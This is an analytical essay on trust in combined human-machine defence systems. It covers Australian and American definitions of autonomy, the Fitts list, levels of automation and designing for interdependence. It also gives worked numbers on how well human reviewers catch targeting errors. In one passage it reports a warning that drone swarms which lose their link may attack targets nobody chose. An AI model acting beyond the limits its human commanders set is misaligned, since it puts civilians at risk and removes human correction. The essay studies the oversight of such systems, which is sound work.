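# Trusted autonomous systems in defence: trust in the combined human and machine

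## What do defence researchers mean by a trusted autonomous system?

In 2016, Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid described a trusted autonomous system as a single system that includes "the machine, the human and their integration". Both were scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group), the research agency of Australia's Department of Defence, and they published the definition in *So, where are all the robots?*, a short article on the agency's website. They wrote that the purpose of integration is to let strengths in some parts of the system make up for weaknesses in others.

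By then, armed forces used many uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. Scholz, Bolia and colleagues (2017) report in *Program Tyche Biennial Report 2015/16 & 2016/17* that one Australian drone, the ScanEagle, flew 6,200 missions and 32,000 hours in Afghanistan. People piloted it remotely, in conditions they could manage. Defence planners next wanted a machine that would keep working in conditions nobody could manage, while a determined enemy tried to defeat it.

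Because the 2016 definition includes the operator in the system, a commander has to examine how the operator and machine work together before depending on the machine. A machine that often fails when working alone may be acceptable because its operator catches the failures. The system may also be dangerous even if the machine passes every test alone, because the operator misreads it.

### Automation and autonomy

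Scholz and Reid judged that nobody had yet acquired a usable system that deserved to be called autonomous, even though engineers had the circuits, sensors, motors, batteries and algorithms. Armed forces had automation, meaning machines that carry out what their designers specified, under conditions that someone keeps within bounds. Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, described a civilian example in his foreword to the report by Scholz and colleagues. At Sydney's automated container port, the operators keep people out of the area where the machines move. When something goes wrong, they shut the machines down and send in a repair team.

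In Australian usage, autonomy is the ability to avoid unacceptable failure while staying open to events nobody planned for. In his slide talk *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, Reid called this ability plasticity and argued that a machine is autonomous only to the extent that it has plasticity. By that standard, he said, the number of deployable autonomous systems was "precisely zero".

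Scholz and Reid argued in the DST Group article that automation works where people can manage the conditions, which nobody can do in a war. Designers respond by making the automation more complex, to cover more of what might happen. This makes the machine harder to verify and less trustworthy. It also needs more complicated help from people, probably when they least want to give it, to contain failures that become more spectacular as the machine becomes more complex. Scholz and Reid concluded that it was not credible to expect autonomy from more automation, and that defence research should work on a different problem.

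Their example was a driverless car contest that Hyundai held in South Korea in October 2014. Four of twelve teams reached the final, in which the cars had to avoid obstacles, stop for pedestrians and obey traffic laws on a test circuit. Everything worked on the first day, but it rained on the second, and a single eight-minute run produced seven kinds of catastrophic failure, such as driving over kerbs and running stop lights. Reflections in the water on the road had apparently disrupted the car's perception. The car could not recover by itself, so an operator had to climb in, reverse it to the road and start it off again. IEEE Spectrum's *Korean Competition Shows Weather Still a Challenge for Autonomous Cars* confirms the format and the rain, and also attributes the cars' trouble to wet roads.

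One bad run in a contest a dozen years ago is weak evidence for a claim about automation in general, but it illustrates the kind of human help that worried Scholz and Reid. The help came by hand after the car failed, on a closed circuit where a person could safely walk up to it.

Scholz's slides, *Towards Machine Plasticity*, list the contest as "called off after rain", along with other cases. Germany cancelled its Euro Hawk surveillance drone in 2013 after judging that it could be verified only at massive expense. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, only one of 24 robots could get up after a fall. For the wet road, Scholz proposed a car that recognises the water and adjusts a threshold in its tracking software. For a robot that had let go of a door, which the wind then blew shut, he proposed that it anticipate this happening again and hold the door with its foot. Both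 remedies change the machine and leave out the human half of the definition. The research that followed also focused more on the machine.

### Measurable risk and fundamental uncertainty

The uncertainty that Scholz and Reid had in mind is of a particular kind. Suppose an engineer can list every outcome ω that might occur and attach a probability p(ω) and a loss L(ω) to each. The expected loss is then

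R = Σ p(ω) L(ω),

and the engineer can work to reduce it. This is measurable risk, the risk of dice and of machine parts with known failure rates. Under what the DST Group article terms "fundamental uncertainty", nobody can write the list. An outcome that is missing from it adds nothing to the sum, however terrible it would be, so a low R may mean only that the engineer did not think of the thing that will go wrong.

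Reid gave two reasons why the usual remedies do not help. The first concerns averages. A good average is no comfort to a force that cannot survive the first failure, because an average describes what happens over many trials and a destroyed force has no more trials. The second concerns data. Learning from records assumes that the process behind them is stationary, meaning that its rules do not change, and ergodic, meaning roughly that a long enough record of one run converges on the average over all possible runs:

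(1/n) Σ f(x_t) → E[f] as n grows.

Reid thought that almost every project to build an autonomous system relies on some such assumption, and that it fails in war. He drew on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war is unpredictable because of friction and the interaction of opponents as well as chance. An enemy who has studied how a machine behaves will change his own behaviour, and the old records will then no longer match the conditions the machine faces.

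Reid cited K-systems and Bernoulli systems as examples of non-ergodic processes, but both are ergodic in standard ergodic theory. They show that a process can be unpredictable even when its long-run averages settle to fixed values. The argument about war does not depend on these examples, because an adaptive enemy is enough to break stationarity.

He advised commanders to split their resources in two. They would first hedge against outcomes that would end the operation, then use the rest for gambles with high possible returns and losses they could withstand. Uncrewed machines can help with both, but a machine that is too expensive to lose is unsuitable for gambles, so unit cost directly affects how the machines can be used.

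Scholz proposed using viability theory, a mathematical tool, to keep a machine within bounds. Let K be the set of states that the designers accept, and let x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) mean that from state x the system may move in any of the directions in F(x). The viability kernel of K is the set of starting states from which at least one path stays inside K forever. From any other state in K, every path eventually leaves K. A second program could run alongside the autonomous one and check its decisions against the kernel. In war, however, it is hard to specify K and F beforehand, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Even from a state in the kernel, the machine can be sure of staying in K only if it, and not its enemy, chooses the path.

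### The American case against levels of autonomy

Four years before the Australian article, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) argued that the human and the machine belong in one unit of analysis. The report was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense. It describes autonomy as a capability of the larger human-machine system, and argues that people misunderstand autonomy when they treat it as a property of a vehicle in isolation. It holds that "all autonomous systems are joint human-machine cognitive systems", and that designing them means designing human-system collaboration.

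The task force directed much of its criticism at "levels of autonomy", scales that run from full human control towards full delegation to the computer. Many of these derive from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's early work for NASA, which gave people terms for describing who was doing what at a given moment in a mission. The US services had turned such scales into roadmaps in which each level was a milestone for machine builders. The task force objected that a mission consists of many functions at once, each with its own division of work between human and computer, and that this division changes during the mission. No single level describes a drone that follows its route unaided while a person directs its camera and makes every decision about its weapon.

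The other objection, a practical one, was that designers who work up through levels of machine function attend to the machine and neglect the displays and tools operators use to confirm that it is pursuing the right priorities. The services then need extra staff to fill the gaps, and the system is brittle when something unforeseen happens. The task force advised the Pentagon to abandon levels and to examine, for each design, who in the chain of command uses a function, how the division of work changes over the phases of a mission, and what is lost in one respect when another improves. One of the losses it listed was brittleness, which accompanies more precise results in situations designers understand well. Something similar happened in the rain at the Hyundai contest. Members also linked new kinds of failure in more autonomous platforms to deaths from friendly fire.

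The two groups used the word "autonomy" differently, which can look like a disagreement about facts. The task force counted as autonomous any function that a person delegates to the machine, including automatic ones such as automated take-off and landing, waypoint navigation and returning to base after losing the radio link. It complained that the services used these functions too little. Scholz and Reid would call them automation. The more serious disagreement was over whether people are right to fear autonomous systems. The task force considered the image of computers taking uncontrolled action a misperception that held back adoption, since software contains the limits its designers put there. Scholz and Reid wrote that people "rightly fear" the potential unboundedness of autonomous systems.

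The task force also stated that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". The phrase is so broad that the claim is hard to refute, and it sets no minimum for what the supervisor must see, understand or have time to do.

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon research briefing, started from the report's definition and framework. In Australia, opinion was divided within the defence research agency, DST Group. Its report *Trusted Autonomy* (Wheeler, 2015), published eleven months before Scholz and Reid's article, defined trusted autonomy as a field of research that aims "to minimise operator intervention and oversight". Wheeler equated trustworthiness with how well a system performs a stated task without an operator stepping in. He also saw little use in separating autonomy from automation, because the law treats both as machines that relieve a person of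 some decisions.

Wheeler's approach has the advantage that a tester can apply it, by giving the machine a task and recording how it performs without human help. But it counts every human intervention against the machine, while under the 2016 definition an intervention may be part of how the system is meant to work. Most of the later disputes involve this difference between trust in a tested machine and trust in the combined human and machine.

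### Trust, reliance and the loop

Researchers define trust as a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and failure would have consequences. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify depending on the system, whether or not anyone trusts it. Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, as distinct from how they feel about it. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag.

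The remaining terms describe the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can watch the machine and stop it. A human out of the loop has no part in the machine's actions after someone has started it.

Whether trust is well placed depends as much on the situation as on the machine. A spectator who trusted the Hyundai cars after the dry first day had good reason to, but the same trust was badly miscalibrated the next morning, even though nobody had altered the cars.

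### From Program Tyche to a research centre

DST Group had been funding research on these ideas through Program Tyche since July 2015. In the DST Group article, the program's four themes were the foundations of autonomy, how to realise them in cognitive machines, machines as trustworthy partners, and how to build all this into new platforms, sensors and effectors. A year later, Scholz and colleagues listed the themes as human-machine integration, high-level autonomy, machine-machine interaction and embodied autonomy. Four of the sixteen topics under these themes concerned human-machine integration. The others included planning, swarms, long-range navigation for drones and an undersea glider, although some of these also involved a human supervisor.

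The largest effort on integration studied one operator commanding several highly autonomous vehicles. Its researchers looked at workload, the operator's mental model of the machine, and transparency, which is how far a machine shows its operator what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. One university partner worked on automation that could detect how busy its operator was, and another worked on recognising emotion in speech. The team built prototype displays and simulators, and took part in the allied IMPACT trials of software for controlling many vehicles at once.

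A second project examined where in a military headquarters autonomous software should be placed. A third explored controlling robots by gesture, using an armband, a small commercial drone and touch feedback. It worked towards a shared-control scheme that would balance human and machine authority. Its trial had ethics approval but no reported results yet.

The fourth took up decisions about life and death. Psychologists at Macquarie University gave people a civilian version of the trolley problem and asked how many lives saved would justify a given number lost. The choice stood in for proportionality, the legal rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. The subjects' reasoning was complex and varied widely. The researchers therefore recommended building an algorithm from variables that lawyers could defend, then testing whether military personnel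 trusted it. If people disagree about how to weigh lives saved against lives lost, someone has to choose whose judgement to build into the machine.

All this was early work, and most of the achievements Scholz and colleagues listed were prototypes, plans, papers and workshops. Among the achievements on integration, they listed no comparison of a human-machine team with the human alone or the machine alone.

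In *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) kept the distinction between automation and autonomy and quoted the Defense Science Board on human-system collaboration. They added that if both parties are autonomous, the machine must also assess whether to trust the human. One contributed chapter discussed a machine that refuses a goal, for instance because it has information that the action would be illegal. Discussions of oversight tend to leave out cases like this, in which the machine makes up for a human weakness.

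The editors also borrowed a distinction from popular psychology. Interdependent partners work together but can each carry on alone if communication fails, while co-dependent partners function only as a pair, so damage to one damages the other. Treating human and machine as one system carries a similar risk, because an enemy can separate them by jamming the radio link. The editors proposed independence as a fallback state, but this means relying on the machine when no person can correct it.

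In 2018 part of Program Tyche moved into the larger Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems, the first such centre for Australian defence. Australian Defence Magazine reported funding of A$50 million over seven years for smart machines "based on advanced human-machine teaming concepts". According to GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020), the government's public record, the grant was worth A$55 million including sales tax and ran from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024. The founding members were BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the company DefendTex and the Department of Defence. The first three projects went to BAE Systems for land, Thales for the sea, and Lockheed Martin for air and space.

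Christopher Pyne, the minister for defence industry, justified the spending with the 2016 argument. He said in GovTechReview's *Trusted autonomous systems developed for Defence* that robots in mines and factories work well in controlled environments but do not suit the uncertain situations in which Defence operates. The Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TAS-DCRC)* lists the centre's aims as self-sufficient, survivable and self-aware machines, then systems aware of their human partners and of context, then faster deployment and lower cost.

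The fullest account of what the centre produced comes from its own chief executive, Glen Schafer, who told Defence Connect that it had delivered 23 projects and two activities for the common good. The projects ranged from software that identifies objects in images to an autonomy trial on a former patrol boat. The common-good work included a toolkit for legal and ethical risks, an online resource for operators of uncrewed systems and a code of practice for autonomous vessels. Schafer reported several million dollars in continued investment and purchase orders for one product, but gave no figures on how people performed with any of the centre's products. Thales reported that its project on clearing sea mines received more than A$14 million from the partners over three years and ended with a prototype demonstration in Sydney.

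People in the field sometimes use the standard terms loosely, as in the BAE Systems project. Its software would let several uncrewed ground vehicles carry out a mission at the same time while identifying and evading threats. In ASDNews' *Laying the Groundwork for a Next Generation Trusted* (2024), Lieutenant Colonel Rachael Ayoub of the Australian Army praised a demonstration on M113 armoured vehicles for "still maintaining a human in the loop directing the system". One person directing several moving vehicles can hardly approve everything they do, so she probably meant what researchers would call a human on the loop.

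After the grant's term ended in June 2024, the work spread over several programs, none of which was named as its successor. EX2 reported that trusted autonomy remained one of six technology priorities in Australian defence strategy. A new body, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, had taken over funding for Ghost Shark, a very large autonomous submarine, from the fund that had also paid for the research centre. The accelerator has a program for emerging technologies worth A$60 million over three years, but the three contracts in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence backs local next generation innovation* (2025) were for information warfare and quantum technology. University research also continued. The University of Adelaide's *CADR-RAS 2024 Showcase* (2024) presented 22 projects on robotics and autonomous systems from a defence research centre involving 11 universities.

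Scholz and Reid defined the purpose of integration but left others to find out whether any given integration achieves it, and that question stayed open as the institutions changed. When integration succeeds, the human and machine complement each other, doing better together than either does alone because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. But joining them can also add weaknesses that neither had, such as a late handover or a display that hides a fault. The operator who backed the Hyundai car onto the road was part of the system under the original definition. An observer could score that run as a human making up for a machine's weakness, or as a system that failed in seven ways in eight minutes. To choose between these interpretations, someone would have to run the same course with the car alone, with a driver alone and with both.

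## Can work be divided by what humans and machines each do well?

One way to let the strengths of some parts of a system make up for the weaknesses of others is to list what people and machines each do better and assign the work accordingly. American psychologists drew up the best-known such list in 1951 for a government board planning the future of air traffic control. It appears in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), which Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited and wrote with nine colleagues. Engineers later called it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

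### The Fitts list

The list has eleven entries. Six describe what people did better than the machines of the day:

- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule
- exercising judgement

Machines were better at the other five:

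- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which includes computation
- doing many things at once

Fitts and his colleagues gave reasons for each entry. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and people recognise their own car from any angle and under any amount of dust. But when experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft. An autopilot would have reacted much sooner.

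Suppose one operator commands four small uncrewed aircraft searching 80 kilometres of coastline for a hidden motorboat. If the designer follows the list, the aircraft fly the search pattern, watch the whole shore at once and flag anything shaped like a boat. The operator decides whether each flagged shape is the boat and deals with surprises. If each aircraft flags a shape every four minutes and the operator needs 45 seconds to judge one, the operator receives one shape a minute and is busy three-quarters of the time.

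### Which entries still hold

In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build. Sixty years later, in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) reviewed whether the list's entries still held. Computers had become about a billion times faster and, under certain circumstances, were better than people at recognising faces and reading lips. Machine learning had given them a form of inductive reasoning, and statistical prediction competed with human judgement. De Winter and Dodou still thought that in highly automated systems the person's role was to follow the bigger picture and improvise.

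That assessment is now fifteen years old, and machines have improved too much since then for anyone to divide work by it. A designer in 2026 cannot give pattern recognition, recall, induction or planning to a person simply because they are listed as human strengths. The only safe way to divide the work is to test the particular machine on the particular task, in the conditions in which it will operate.

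The entries in Fitts's 1951 list on speed, computation and simultaneous work have held up best. The entry on reliability at routine tasks has held up less well, because software that learns from data behaves differently from the machines of 1951. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024), a paper on combat AI from a US contractor and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, describes deep learning systems as excellent at patterns but often weak on unique specifics. Developers can reduce the randomness in such systems but cannot remove it. The machines Fitts knew were exact and could hardly perceive patterns, so learned software nearly reverses his list on these two points.

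Humans may still be more flexible than machines, though this is less certain than it was. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies tidy photographs accurately but struggles with blurred, dark or cluttered ones. Newer models can handle more unfamiliar material, and people also fail when surprised. On the coastline, testing would need to establish whether the operator or the software deals better with sea glare and fishing nets.

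Judgement is harder to assign to the human or the machine because the word covers two kinds of decision. Some decisions have a right answer, such as whether a shape is a boat, so a tester can score the human and the machine on them. Others, such as how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth, have no right answer, and the subjects in the Macquarie University experiments disagreed widely about choices of that kind. The reason to leave this second kind of decision to a person is that somebody must be accountable for it, which has little to do with who performs better.

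### Three objections

Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 to comparing people and machines at all. De Winter and Dodou quote him as accepting that the facts in every version of the list were correct. But he argued that once a designer describes a person's work in terms that also fit a machine, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better, and the designer ends up trying to "design the man out of the system". Jordan held that people and machines are complementary because they differ in kind, since people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible.

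Fitts had seen the same difficulty a year earlier. He wrote that if psychologists fully understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to perform it as well or better. Each function the list assigns to humans might therefore be there only because psychologists do not yet fully understand it. By then Fitts also thought he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list. Jordan's contrast between people and machines has since weakened, because learned software is more flexible and less consistent than the machines he described. Jordan's argument also does not show that combining a person with a machine will improve results.

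In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined how automation affects operators of industrial processes who are expected to take over when conditions become abnormal. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. The operator also keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets the everyday practice needed to prepare for them. *AI and the ironies of automation* quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", and applies it to the common advice that a person should check everything a language model produces.

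On the coastline, an operator who has not flown by hand for months may have to recover an aircraft caught in a sudden downdraught between cliffs. If the other three aircraft keep sending images of shapes, those images will pile up while the operator recovers the aircraft.

The 1951 report already gave much of this warning. Fitts and his colleagues thought people were poor monitors and called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping someone alert. They doubted that a person could take over from a failed machine without having understood the traffic picture in the minutes before it failed, and they expected pilots who relied on autopilots to lose some of their skill. They therefore proposed that machines should monitor people and stop them from breaking basic safety rules, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The chairman of the committee that commissioned the report wrote in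 the foreword that readers might dispute this view of human monitoring, and that research could settle the matter. The much-copied list omitted all of these concerns about monitoring, takeover and skill loss. Strauch, in a later article also called *Ironies of Automation*, judged the problems Bainbridge described still unresolved and linked them to later incidents and accidents.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that automation changes the work itself, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They criticised the assumption that a designer can move a task from person to machine without changing anything else. They wanted designers to ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" instead of asking who does what.

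The coastline search shows the kind of work they meant. The operator has to know which aircraft sent an image, whether that aircraft has since moved on, and whether two images show the same hull. None of these tasks existed when one crew flew one aircraft and looked out of the window, and the list assigns them to neither humans nor machines. They also take time. If a faulty aircraft occupies the operator for three minutes, three shapes accumulate, which is 135 seconds of work. New shapes take up 45 seconds of every minute, leaving 15 seconds for the backlog, so the operator needs nine minutes to catch up.

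De Winter and Dodou defended the list against these critics. They argued that engineers can use theories of complementarity to identify what to consider but never to decide whether to automate a given function, and that such theories are hard to prove wrong. They treated the list as a simple scientific theory which predicts that people automate what machines do better, and they argued that this prediction matches how automation has developed in aviation, robotics and cars.

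This defence is more useful for explaining past automation than for designing new systems. The prediction stays true only if someone keeps updating the list's entries, and after enough updates little remains of it except the claim that people automate what machines do better. A record of what engineers have automated also doesn't show that the resulting systems worked well. But the complaint about the critics is fair, because their advice to "make them get along" is no more usable than the list until someone turns it into requirements that an engineer can build and test.

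### Levels of automation

An early improvement was to allow for degrees of automation between wholly human and wholly automatic. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests an action and either carries it out if the person approves or gives the person a limited time to veto it. At the highest, it decides and acts without regard to the person. Later researchers set the level separately for each stage of a task, which they divided into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

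This gives the designer of the coastline search more choices than the list. The aircraft can gather images with no supervision, sort them with some, and descend for a closer look only when the operator agrees. The levels can also change during the mission, so that the software judges the clearest shapes by itself when the operator falls behind. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review by Emilie Roth and colleagues that treats allocation as a search among alternatives, each with its own trade-offs.

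*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) considers systems that reassign tasks between a human leader and machines as conditions change. If a learned component reassigns the tasks, the leader no longer chooses which part of the system acts and may be unable to justify what it did.

A level also sets who has authority, but not what the human or the machine must know. Suppose an aircraft gives its operator 20 seconds to veto a descent. That level is well defined, but an operator who cannot tell why the aircraft is about to descend has no basis for deciding whether to veto. The Defense Science Board's task force rejected levels partly for this reason.

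### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed an alternative they called coactive design, which starts from how the parties depend on each other. The designer breaks the mission into small tasks and asks of each who could do it alone, who could do it only with help, and who could make the result more reliable by helping even when the other party can manage alone. From the answers, the designer works out what information and control must pass between the parties, then builds the displays and software to carry them.

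Three requirements recur. Each party must be able to see the other's state and current activity (observability), plan around what the other will do next (predictability), and change the other's course when necessary (directability). Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (2004) adds predictability and the need for all members to control how much effort coordination takes.

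The operator and the aircraft need information from each other. The operator needs to see why an aircraft flagged a shape and where it will fly next, and the aircraft must receive a signal showing whether the operator has looked at the image, so that it can stay nearby or move on. When the operator recognises a fishing harbour, they use one instruction to make all four aircraft ignore the boats moored there. When glare spoils an aircraft's view, the aircraft reports the glare instead of sending back an image of empty beach as if it had searched the area properly.

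If this cooperation halved the number of flagged shapes, the operator would spend 22.5 seconds of each minute judging them and could clear the backlog from a three-minute interruption in less than two minutes. The halving is an assumption, and giving instructions also takes time, so designers would have to show that the cooperation saves more work than it creates.

The requirements can also conflict. *Ten challenges* points out that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable. An aircraft that keeps revising its route to suit the light may search better but leave its operator unsure where it is. More capable machines still need this kind of design. In *No AI is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) observe that pilots usually need longer training for more advanced airliners than for older ones, and argue that the more intelligent a machine is, the better its means of working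 with people must be.

### When the radio link fails

Now let an enemy jam the link between the operator and all four aircraft for 20 minutes.

| Task | Divided by the list | Designed for interdependence | Lost with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the search pattern | Aircraft | Aircraft show their planned routes and the operator can change them | Any change of route by the operator |
| Flag possible boats | Aircraft | Aircraft, using the operator's instructions on what to ignore | New instructions; the old ones still apply |
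| Identify the boat | Operator | Aircraft rank the candidates and give reasons; the operator confirms | All identification in the list design; confirmation in the other |
| Cover for a failed aircraft | Operator | Aircraft propose a new division and the operator adjusts it | All cover in the list design; in the other, the operator's adjustments |

In the design based on the list, only the operator can recognise the boat, so this function is lost while the link is down. The aircraft keep flying and storing images, but they cannot tell if they pass over the boat. When the link returns, 20 shapes are waiting. Checking them takes 15 minutes of work, but the operator has only 15 spare seconds in each minute and so needs an hour, by which time the boat may have gone.

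The interdependent design keeps more, but it also has more to lose. If the lower rate of flags persists, ten shapes are waiting and the operator clears them in 12 minutes. But the rate may rise, because the operator's corrections kept it low, and moored boats in the next harbour along the coast will fill the queue again. A team that relies heavily on mutual help can do very well with the link and badly without it, which is why Abbass, Scholz and Reid proposed independence as a fallback.

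To provide that fallback, the designer has to decide before launch what each aircraft may do alone. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* uses the term "authorised power" for the actions that a part of the system may take without asking its superior. If no safe action is available, that part enters a fail-safe mode and informs the others. Under jamming, an aircraft can neither ask its superior nor inform the others, so the designer must also decide how to handle every decision that would normally go to the operator. For the search, the rule might be that each aircraft finishes its own strip, stores and ranks its images, stays above a set height and follows nothing it finds. After 20 minutes, it would fly to an agreed point within radio range.

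Of the three requirements, only predictability can still be met when the link is lost. An operator who knows the rule can work out roughly where each aircraft is and when it will reappear, even with a blank screen. But an enemy who has watched earlier flights can do the same and wait at the meeting point. Varying the rule between missions helps against this, as long as the operator always knows which version is in force.

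Independence also makes each aircraft more expensive, because it needs its own recognition software, storage and means of navigation for the periods when nobody can help. This makes the aircraft harder to risk in the gambles that Reid recommended. Part of the case for independence appears in the 1951 report, in which Fitts and his colleagues advised making decisions close to where the information originates, to avoid long communication links. They had pilots and ground controllers in mind. On the coastline, the aircraft has the camera but the operator knows more about the wider situation, so neither is best placed to make every decision.

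Losing a communication link is much more dangerous in an attack than in a search. A search aircraft that continues alone may waste fuel or fail to find the boat, but a drone that continues an attack may kill the wrong people. Feldman and colleagues warn that a swarm that loses communication or members may degrade unpredictably and attack its own drones or targets nobody chose. They want the swarm to detect these failures and disengage its weapons.

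### Complementing people or replacing them

The defence argument for having machines complement people starts from the limits of training data, because people can bring in knowledge from outside the conditions for which a machine was trained. Feldman and colleagues propose specialist operators who know how their machines behave and watch for signs that they are going wrong, much as a mahout knew his elephant. A solution that one operator finds can spread to others. Their modern precedent is "advanced chess", which Garry Kasparov introduced in 1998 and in which a person and a program play as a team. The elephant comparison illustrates the proposal but does not test it, and we can learn little about war from chess, which has fixed rules and a board that both players can see.

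Australian Army planning took a similar approach. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) describes an expectation that autonomous systems would first enhance what soldiers could do and later make new ways of fighting possible, with machines becoming team members in a functional sense. A team in which one person commands four vehicles is attractive to an army with few soldiers, and the army can adopt it without believing that the vehicles can operate alone.

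The reply is that the person is the weak part in fast or jammed combat. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 465 metres in the 1.55 seconds that the pilots in the 1951 report needed to begin moving a control, and identifying the missile would take longer. Jamming can cut the operator off altogether. Feldman and colleagues, who favour human operators, report that Ukraine answered heavy Russian jamming with drones able to work without human supervision. They propose adding software stand-ins, called proxy operators, so that the system can fight at machine speed. This makes people less of a bottleneck, but it leaves open how anyone would correct a stand-in across a jammed link.

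Neads and colleagues quote a warning that a force without fully autonomous systems may be unable to compete with an enemy that has them. They also cite Jai Galliott, who thought the battlefield impact of drones was exaggerated and rejected the idea that an arms race in semi-autonomous robots was inevitable. He thought talk of a capability gap served to justify sacrificing people for the hurried adoption of new technology. The drone war in Ukraine has made it hard to maintain that the impact of drones is exaggerated. Battlefield results cannot settle his objection to treating the race as inevitable, because it is an argument about political choice.

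The reply is strongest for actions that take seconds and for periods without a link. Outside those moments, people still choose the stretch of coast, set the limits on what the aircraft may do alone, and decide whether to send them at all when they expect jamming. On the coastline, the operator has 45 seconds to check each shape, which is enough time to catch an error. The check is less useful the more often the operator and the software misread the same image.

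## When does combining a human and a machine reduce the risk of error?

A person who checks a machine's output reduces risk only by catching errors that the machine makes. Let M be the event that the machine errs on a case, and H the event that the reviewer gets the same case wrong. The error gets through when both happen:

P(M and H) = P(M) × P(H | M)

P(H | M) is the probability that the reviewer misses an error the machine has made. The reviewer's ordinary error rate, P(H), can replace it only if the failures are independent, meaning that the cases the machine gets wrong are no harder than usual for the reviewer.

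### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A machine marks vehicles that it classifies as military targets. It wrongly marks 5% of civilian vehicles. A reviewer working alone would mistake 10% of civilian vehicles for targets. The force attacks a vehicle only if the machine marks it and the reviewer approves.

If the failures are independent, the reviewer misses 10% of the machine's errors, and 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of civilian vehicles get through. Now suppose that the failures have a correlation of 0.3. For two yes-or-no events with probabilities p and q and correlation ρ,

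P(M and H) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

This gives 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.0654, or about 2.5%. The reviewer's overall error rate is still 10%, but the reviewer now misses 49% of the machine's errors. A tester who measured the machine and the reviewer separately would find 5% and 10% in both cases, and could not tell which system had five times the risk of error.

If the reviewer has time to examine only 29% of the marked vehicles, chosen at random, and the rest pass unchecked, the combined error rate is 0.05 × (0.71 + 0.29 × 0.10) = 3.7%, even if the human and machine fail independently.

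| Arrangement | Civilian vehicles wrongly approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50 |
| Reviewer checks every mark, independent failures | 5 |
| Reviewer checks every mark, correlation 0.3 | 25 |
| Reviewer checks 29% of marks, independent failures | 37 |
| Reviewer checks 29% of marks, correlation 0.3 | 43 |

With these error rates, the correlation can range from about −0.08, where the reviewer catches every machine error, to about 0.69, where the reviewer catches none. Compared with independent failures, the best case results in five fewer errors per 1,000 vehicles and the worst in 45 more. Shared failures can therefore raise the combined error rate much more than perfectly opposite failures can lower it.

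Reviewers also veto correct recommendations. Suppose 900 of 1,000 vehicles are civilian and 100 are military, the machine marks 90 of the military ones, and the reviewer wrongly vetoes a tenth of those. At a correlation of 0.3, the review prevents 23 wrong attacks and loses nine targets. If 900 of the vehicles are military and 100 civilian, the same reviewer prevents two or three wrong attacks and loses 81 targets. The review is worthwhile when

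(wrong attacks prevented) × (cost of a wrong attack) > (targets lost) × (cost of a lost target),

leaving aside the cost of delay. The second reviewer would score badly on overall accuracy, but a commander might still want the check, because killing civilians is a different kind of harm from letting a target escape.

A reviewer who can only veto cannot increase the number of civilian vehicles attacked, as long as the machine stays the same. But commanders may accept a more error-prone machine because a person is checking it. If the machine's error rate doubles to 10% and the reviewer still misses 49% of its errors, 4.9% of civilian vehicles are attacked, compared with 5% for the original machine with no reviewer.

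### Why people and machines fail on the same cases

Safety engineers faced this problem in hospitals before it became pressing for weapons. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied breast screening, in which a specialist called a reader examines X-ray films and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. A computer tool highlights features that the reader should examine. The engineers treated the reader and the tool as one system with two components and asked how often it would miss a cancer.

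Suppose that on a particular film the tool misses the cancer with probability m and the reader fails to notice it with probability h. Even if neither influences the other, some films are harder than others, so m and h vary. Averaged over all films,

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + cov(m, h).

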